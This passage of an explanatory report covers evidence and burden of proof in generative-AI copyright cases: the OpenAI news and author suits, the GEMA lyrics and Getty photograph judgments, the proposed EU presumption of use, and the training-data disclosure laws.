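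The paper also shows why downloading and training need separate counts. GPT-3's training ran through Books1 about 1.9 times and Books2 0.43 times. OpenAI says its system avoids repeating an excerpt until it has used the whole dataset. If that was true of GPT-3, about 57 percent of Books2 was never used in training, although OpenAI had copied all of it. Under Judge Alsup's approach, which the authors urge Judge Stein to follow, OpenAI would be liable for the unused books too.

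OpenAI argues that the downloads were part of a single transformative use, as Judge Chhabria held of Meta's downloads in *Kadrey*. The authors reply that OpenAI also used the books in other ways, which are redacted in the public copy. The Authors Guild accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of trading the books with each other. If Judge Stein accepts either point, *Kadrey* becomes a weaker precedent for OpenAI.

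The news plaintiffs are suing over more than 10.8 million works, but according to OpenAI, their experts searched the training data and found only 6.3 million of them. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million.

The publishers also limited their request for judgment without a trial to the clearest matches. The Times and the Daily News group require 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences to appear in the defendants' copy, plus an unbroken run of 16 shared words. An 800-word article has 798 three-word sequences, and each changed word breaks at most three, so a copy with 53 scattered changes could pass the first test. If those changes were evenly spaced, the copy would fail the second test because no run would be longer than about 15 words. Together, the tests accept edited copies but exclude texts that merely share common phrases. Ziff Davis uses different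 thresholds, and the publishers leave works below them for a jury.

Much of this text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of billions of web pages. OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and never bypassed a paywall. A blocklist removes pages by address, so it would miss an article that another site had copied. The blocklist's existence also doesn't show when OpenAI began using it.

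OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, without crawling the web. The license allowed only noncommercial work on language education, research and technology. OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on the collection. As PayAuthors summarizes it, this denial does not cover other models or pretraining.

### Files, messages and testimony

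| Finding | How it came to light | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 verbatim passages in 20 million chats | Search of the logs | OpenAI; the plaintiffs' rates are similar, but they reject the sample |
| 6.3 million articles in OpenAI's training data | Search of the datasets | The plaintiffs' experts, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's text-extraction scripts sometimes drop bylines | Source code | OpenAI, for the purposes of its motion; the sides dispute its intent |
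| OpenAI used LibGen books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Company records | Both sides |
| OpenAI deleted those books over legal concerns | Messages and deletion records | The authors; no ruling |
| Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books | Company records and testimony | Judge Alsup |
| Meta used LibGen after giving up on licenses | Messages and testimony | Judge Chhabria |

Experts can count the copied works by searching files and logs, and a second expert can repeat the search. Messages and testimony can show why the works were copied, but they are easier to quote selectively. The authors quote an OpenAI presentation as saying that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" text. This loosely describes next-word prediction and is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reproduce books, especially since the company built a filter to prevent it.

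Some of the authors' most vivid evidence did not require discovery. The head of OpenAI's work on writing quality posted publicly that he wanted GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's series. The two answers about Martin's novels that Judge Stein relied on were in the authors' complaint.

Source code also doesn't always show what its developers intended. OpenAI says its extraction scripts find and keep the main block of readable text on a web page, so they lose some bylines by accident. The publishers argue in their October brief that OpenAI designed the scripts to remove copyright information (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). Both sides can cite the same code, but messages from the engineers who wrote it may show which reading is right.

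### Who gets to see the evidence

Most discovered evidence never reaches a public file. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery as a party to a lawsuit. The New York Times is similarly restricted in its lawsuit against OpenAI, where its outside lawyers have read OpenAI documents that its reporters may not see.

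The public's right of access becomes stronger when a party files evidence to support a motion. In *Lugosch v. Pyramid* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York held that papers filed for summary judgment carry a strong presumption of public access. Anyone who wants to keep them secret must justify it, and a newspaper or other outsider can ask the judge to unseal them. A protective order alone does not justify secrecy, because it usually lets the parties label documents confidential without a judge's review.

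In January 2025, Judge Chhabria refused Meta's request to seal much of a filing about its use of LibGen. He wrote that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and had little to do with protecting business secrets from competitors. The public learned about the messages in the filing months before he ruled on fair use.

The summary-judgment papers in the OpenAI litigation are far less open. The full October briefs are under seal, and the public copies have gaps at important points. OpenAI quotes an admission by the publishers' expert about traffic to three groups of news sites since ChatGPT's release, but the public copy redacts what happened to the traffic in each case. The author plaintiffs redact the share of new books that AI now produces. The publishers ask for judgment on five kinds of copying, but they redact the description of the fifth throughout their brief.

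On November 6, Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix. Most of those groups presumably worked from the redacted versions. Judges usually try to give their reasons in public, so a ruling may disclose some of the redacted figures. Judge Alsup's opinion, for example, made Anthropic's download counts public.

The publishers left their claims about ChatGPT's answers and retrieval out of their motion against OpenAI, saying those claims must wait for the sanctions ruling. They have asked for judgment on those claims only against Microsoft. Even if the court rules on the motions in full, much of the chat log evidence may therefore remain untested.

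A settlement can end the inquiry. Anthropic settled *Bartz* before the trial planned for December 2025, so no jury heard its employees explain the downloads. It agreed to destroy the pirated files, except any it must preserve for other cases. The settlement covered past conduct and did not release claims over Claude's answers.

Evidence can still pass from one case to another if a judge allows it. Judge van Keulen's order for the text of Anthropic's pirated books also gave the music publishers the unredacted *Bartz* briefs, soon after Anthropic agreed to settle that case (PayAuthors). Greg Brockman's journal likewise reached the copyright plaintiffs through Elon Musk's suit. Such transfers let more lawyers read the evidence, but do not by themselves make it public.

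### Evidence about behavior other than copying

The copyright cases have produced a little evidence about other ways AI products behave and affect users. OpenAI's economist analyzed individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. The publishers criticize the analysis but, according to OpenAI, offer no comparable study. They cite Microsoft's internal measurements, which showed that users of its Copilot assistant clicked through to news sites less often than users of ordinary Bing search. The public copy redacts the size of the drop, according to PPC Land.

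Both findings could be true, since a user may click fewer links in an AI answer and still visit a favorite newspaper directly. Clicks are also an incomplete measure of harm, because copyright law does not protect the facts a reader may have wanted from the article.

Discovery has so far added little to the public record on safety. No internal safety test obtained through discovery appears to have become public in the injury suits against OpenAI. Public knowledge of those cases comes mainly from users' conversations, many of which the families already had. The Raine family's complaint alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, but the family filed it before discovery began. The Tumbler Ridge documents that Judge Corley ordered released on December 8 also concern a user's conversations.

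The injury suits are more likely than the copyright suits to lead to discovery of such tests. A family that alleges negligence must show what a careful company would have done, so it matters how OpenAI tested ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users and what it did with the results. Copyright plaintiffs have no similar reason to request those tests. If OpenAI settles the injury suits first, as Character.AI settled Megan Garcia's, the tests may stay in the lawyers' files.

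## Presumptions and disclosure laws: proving copying without discovery

Most of the evidence in the American cases came to light because plaintiffs in the United States can search an opponent's files before proving anything. Few other countries allow this on a similar scale. A German plaintiff must allege specific facts and offer evidence for each. The judge can order the defendant to hand over a particular document, but not to open its archives to a general search. A 2004 European Union directive lets courts order a suspected infringer to produce evidence, but the rightsholder must first present the evidence it can reasonably obtain and specify what it wants. English courts make each side disclose documents, usually more narrowly than American courts do, and English lawyers rarely question witnesses before trial.

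An author outside the United States may therefore never see what a training dataset contains. A legal system can compensate by shifting the burden of proof, for instance by presuming that a company used a book until the company shows otherwise. It can also require companies to disclose their training data before anyone sues. Two European judgments of November 2025 show how far a claimant can get without either measure.

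### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats it as undisputed that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. GEMA still had to prove that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained them.

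Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the author, the chorus and the first two verses. They made sure ChatGPT was not searching the web. The answers were altered versions of the lyrics, but they convinced the court that the models had memorized the songs.

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that memorized lyrics are a copy under German law even if nobody can locate a separate record of them in the weights. It was enough that a user could make the text visible again. The court also found that the exception for text and data mining covers assembling a dataset but not training a model on it (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

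The court also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing answers, though it said that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes such an answer. OpenAI accused The New York Times of contriving its prompts, and GEMA largely avoided that objection by asking questions any fan might ask. GEMA was still partly open to it because some of the tests used customized versions of ChatGPT that the lawyers had described as experts able to reproduce any lyrics in full.

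GEMA sent OpenAI a warning letter on November 6, 2024, and won its case on November 11, 2025. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to pay damages in an amount to be set later, and to account for its use of the lyrics and the resulting revenue since ChatGPT's launch. In this system, the defendant provides this accounting only after it has lost, and only for the works in the case.

The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The EU's highest court is considering a related case about Google's Gemini chatbot. One of the court's advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

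GEMA's method works only for text that a model has memorized. Lyrics suit it well because they are short and appear on many websites, and according to the judgment, repetition in the training data makes a model more likely to reproduce a text. If the chatbot does not reproduce a work, the claimant has learned very little, because the company may have trained on the work without the model memorizing it.

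### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, had far more evidence than GEMA but proved less about copying. It accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records 12 days of hearings in June 2025, with factual witnesses and technical experts.

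Shortly before closing arguments, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had been trained in the United Kingdom. UK copyright law does not cover copying abroad, so Getty dropped its claim over the training. It also dropped its claim over the images that Stable Diffusion generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court noted that Getty had pursued the abandoned claims "at vast expense". She had the order record how those claims ended so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

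One copyright claim remained. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, but not that the model stored any of Getty's photographs. Smith rejected the claim, writing that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). She gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the question before. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

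The two courts had different evidence when they reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether weights contain copies. GEMA had nine songs that the model had reproduced, while Getty conceded that its photographs were not stored in the model. The models also differ. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and recovered only about 100 near-copies, so Smith's finding is probably right for almost every photograph in the training data. A claimant who had extracted one of those 100 images might have persuaded her that the weights contained a copy of it.

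The Munich court has since dealt with the problem that defeated Getty. On July 31, 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled against Suno, an American AI music company, and forbade it to copy GEMA's works in the United States for training. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court applied American fair use law to that copying and found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. The court based its jurisdiction on a German law about collecting societies, so the ruling may not help an author who sues alone.

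### The proposal to presume use

GEMA did not have to prove that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, because nobody disputed it. When a company does not admit to training on a work, an author without discovery may be unable to prove it. On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a remedy (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*).

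The remedy is a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as fact until the other side disproves it. If an AI company had not fully met its disclosure duties, the court would presume that it had used the author's work for training or retrieval. An author who won in court would also recover reasonable legal costs from the company. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee text behind the resolution, describes a duty to itemize every protected work used.

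The case for the presumption rests on three premises:

- Only the company knows what its dataset contains.
- The company can check for a given work far more cheaply than the author can.
- A company that could easily answer and does not is probably hiding something, or at least should bear the risk of a mistake.

Courts already do something similar when a party withholds information. American judges can treat facts as established against a party that disobeys a discovery order. German courts may treat an allegation as admitted if the defendant alone knows the facts and refuses to give details.

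The obvious objection is that, to clear itself, the company would have to show that none of the trillions of words in its data came from one particular novel. Technology companies also complain about the burden more generally. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports warnings that the Parliament's demands could cripple European developers.

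It is much easier for a company to prove that it did not use a book when there is a finite set of data to search. By matching word sequences, a hundred computers that each read a gigabyte per second could check 300 terabytes of text for thousands of books in about 50 minutes. If no long sequence from a book turns up, the company has good evidence that it did not use the book in that language. If only one paragraph turns up, it probably came from a review that quoted it.

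This reply fails when the company no longer has the data, as with the LibGen files OpenAI deleted in 2022. A company that destroyed its records after a disclosure law took effect would deserve the presumption, but one that discarded them years earlier for ordinary reasons might not. The reply also fails for a business that only runs someone else's model. The committee text extends the presumption to such deployers, but a hospital that licenses a chatbot has never had the training data and cannot search it.

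The itemized list is a bigger problem. As the report acknowledges, copyright arises automatically, without registration. A crawl of the web therefore contains billions of protected items, including blog posts, product reviews and holiday photographs, and no register lists their owners. Hardly any developer could list them all. If an incomplete list triggers the presumption, the presumption would apply to almost every model and every work.

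Such a presumption would often be wrong. If a company trained on one novel in ten and could not rebut the presumption, and every novelist relied on it, courts would wrongly find use in nine cases out of ten. They would make fewer of these errors if authors first had to offer some sign of use. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 does this, presuming use only when some indication, such as the model's output, makes it plausible.

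Axel Voss, the German member who wrote the committee report, listed reversal of the burden of proof among the measures that lawmakers must weigh "very carefully". The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Even if the presumption became law, it would establish only that the company used the work, and the company could still argue that a copyright exception allowed the use.

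### What disclosure laws reveal

Disclosure laws give authors information without a lawsuit, but the amount varies greatly.

| Law | What a rightsholder learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-content summary | The main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | In force for new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | A general description of the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material | In force since January 1, 2026 |
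| TRAIN Act (federal bill) | Whether the developer used the rightsholder's own works | Proposed |

The European summary is most useful to website owners. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers must name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies may list fewer. A newspaper can look for its own domain in the list, but a novelist can at most find the name of a collection that might include the book, because developers do not have to list titles. Voss called the summary "completely inadequate" for this reason. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the requirement.

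California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about the data behind any generative AI system released since 2022. It must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether any of it is under copyright. Nearly every large developer can truthfully say that some of it is, so an author can't learn from that answer whether a particular book was used. The law has no penalties of its own. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

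The proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer if they believe in good faith that it trained on their work. The owner would sign a sworn declaration and request the subpoena from the clerk of a federal court. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the training material, or records that identify it, but only for that owner's works. If it did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works.

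This design avoids the main fault in the Parliament's proposal because the developer would only need to search its data for the works that someone asked about, not list everything in it. Only a failure to answer would trigger the presumption. The developer could index its data once and then answer requests in batches. The main burden would be checking who owns each work, and that burden would grow with the number of requests.

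Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### One author and one book

Suppose a novelist suspects that an AI company trained on a book she published in 2015, which sold a few thousand copies. The table compares her options. The times for lawsuits are only a rough guide because they come from the cases above, which better-funded claimants brought.

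| Route | What she would get | Cost to her | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Perhaps the name of a collection that might include her book | None | An afternoon |
| Prompting the chatbot | Proof if it repeats long passages, otherwise almost nothing | A subscription | A few days |
| German lawsuit based on the chatbot's answers | An order to stop, damages and an account of the use, if prompting worked | Court and lawyers' fees, which the loser mostly pays | About a year, plus appeals |
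| English lawsuit | Documents and testimony, but no remedy for training abroad | Very high, and she may have to pay the company's costs if she loses | Almost three years to judgment |
| American lawsuit | A search of the data, and records of how the company got the book | Beyond her means alone; often nothing up front in a class action | One to three years or more |
| TRAIN Act subpoena, if enacted | Records showing whether the company used the book | A court fee and perhaps an hour or two of a lawyer's time | Weeks, if the company complies |
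| Presumption of use, if enacted | A finding that the company used the book unless it proves otherwise | A lawsuit, with costs recoverable if she wins | As long as a lawsuit, without the dispute over the data |

Prompting is unlikely to work for her. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel far better known than hers. She could hire someone to repeat that test on a model with downloadable weights for a small sum, without a court's permission. But a low score would not show that the company had left her book out of the training data.

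A better free option, which doesn't depend on disclosure laws, is the LibGen search tool that The Atlantic published in 2025. She can check within minutes whether her book is in LibGen, then compare the result with what earlier lawsuits revealed. Judges have found that Anthropic and Meta downloaded books from LibGen, and OpenAI accepts that it used LibGen for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A match would be good evidence that one of those companies had her book, if the book was already in the collection when the company made its copy. For a developer that hasn't been through discovery, she would have to rely on its published summary to name the collection.

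Suing alone in the United States would make little financial sense. Even the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement, which she could seek only if she had registered her copyright in time, is far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI says it has spent on discovery with the news publishers. A class action spreads that cost, and the *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. But she would have received nothing from it if she had never registered her copyright, even if Anthropic had downloaded the book.

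The TRAIN Act subpoena would best suit an author who only wants to know whether a developer used her book, since the company can look that up. But she would have no practical way to check the answer without suing and obtaining discovery. The bill penalizes a developer that doesn't respond, but one that searched only its current datasets, or overlooked a copy with a damaged title, could tell her in good faith that it had never used her book.
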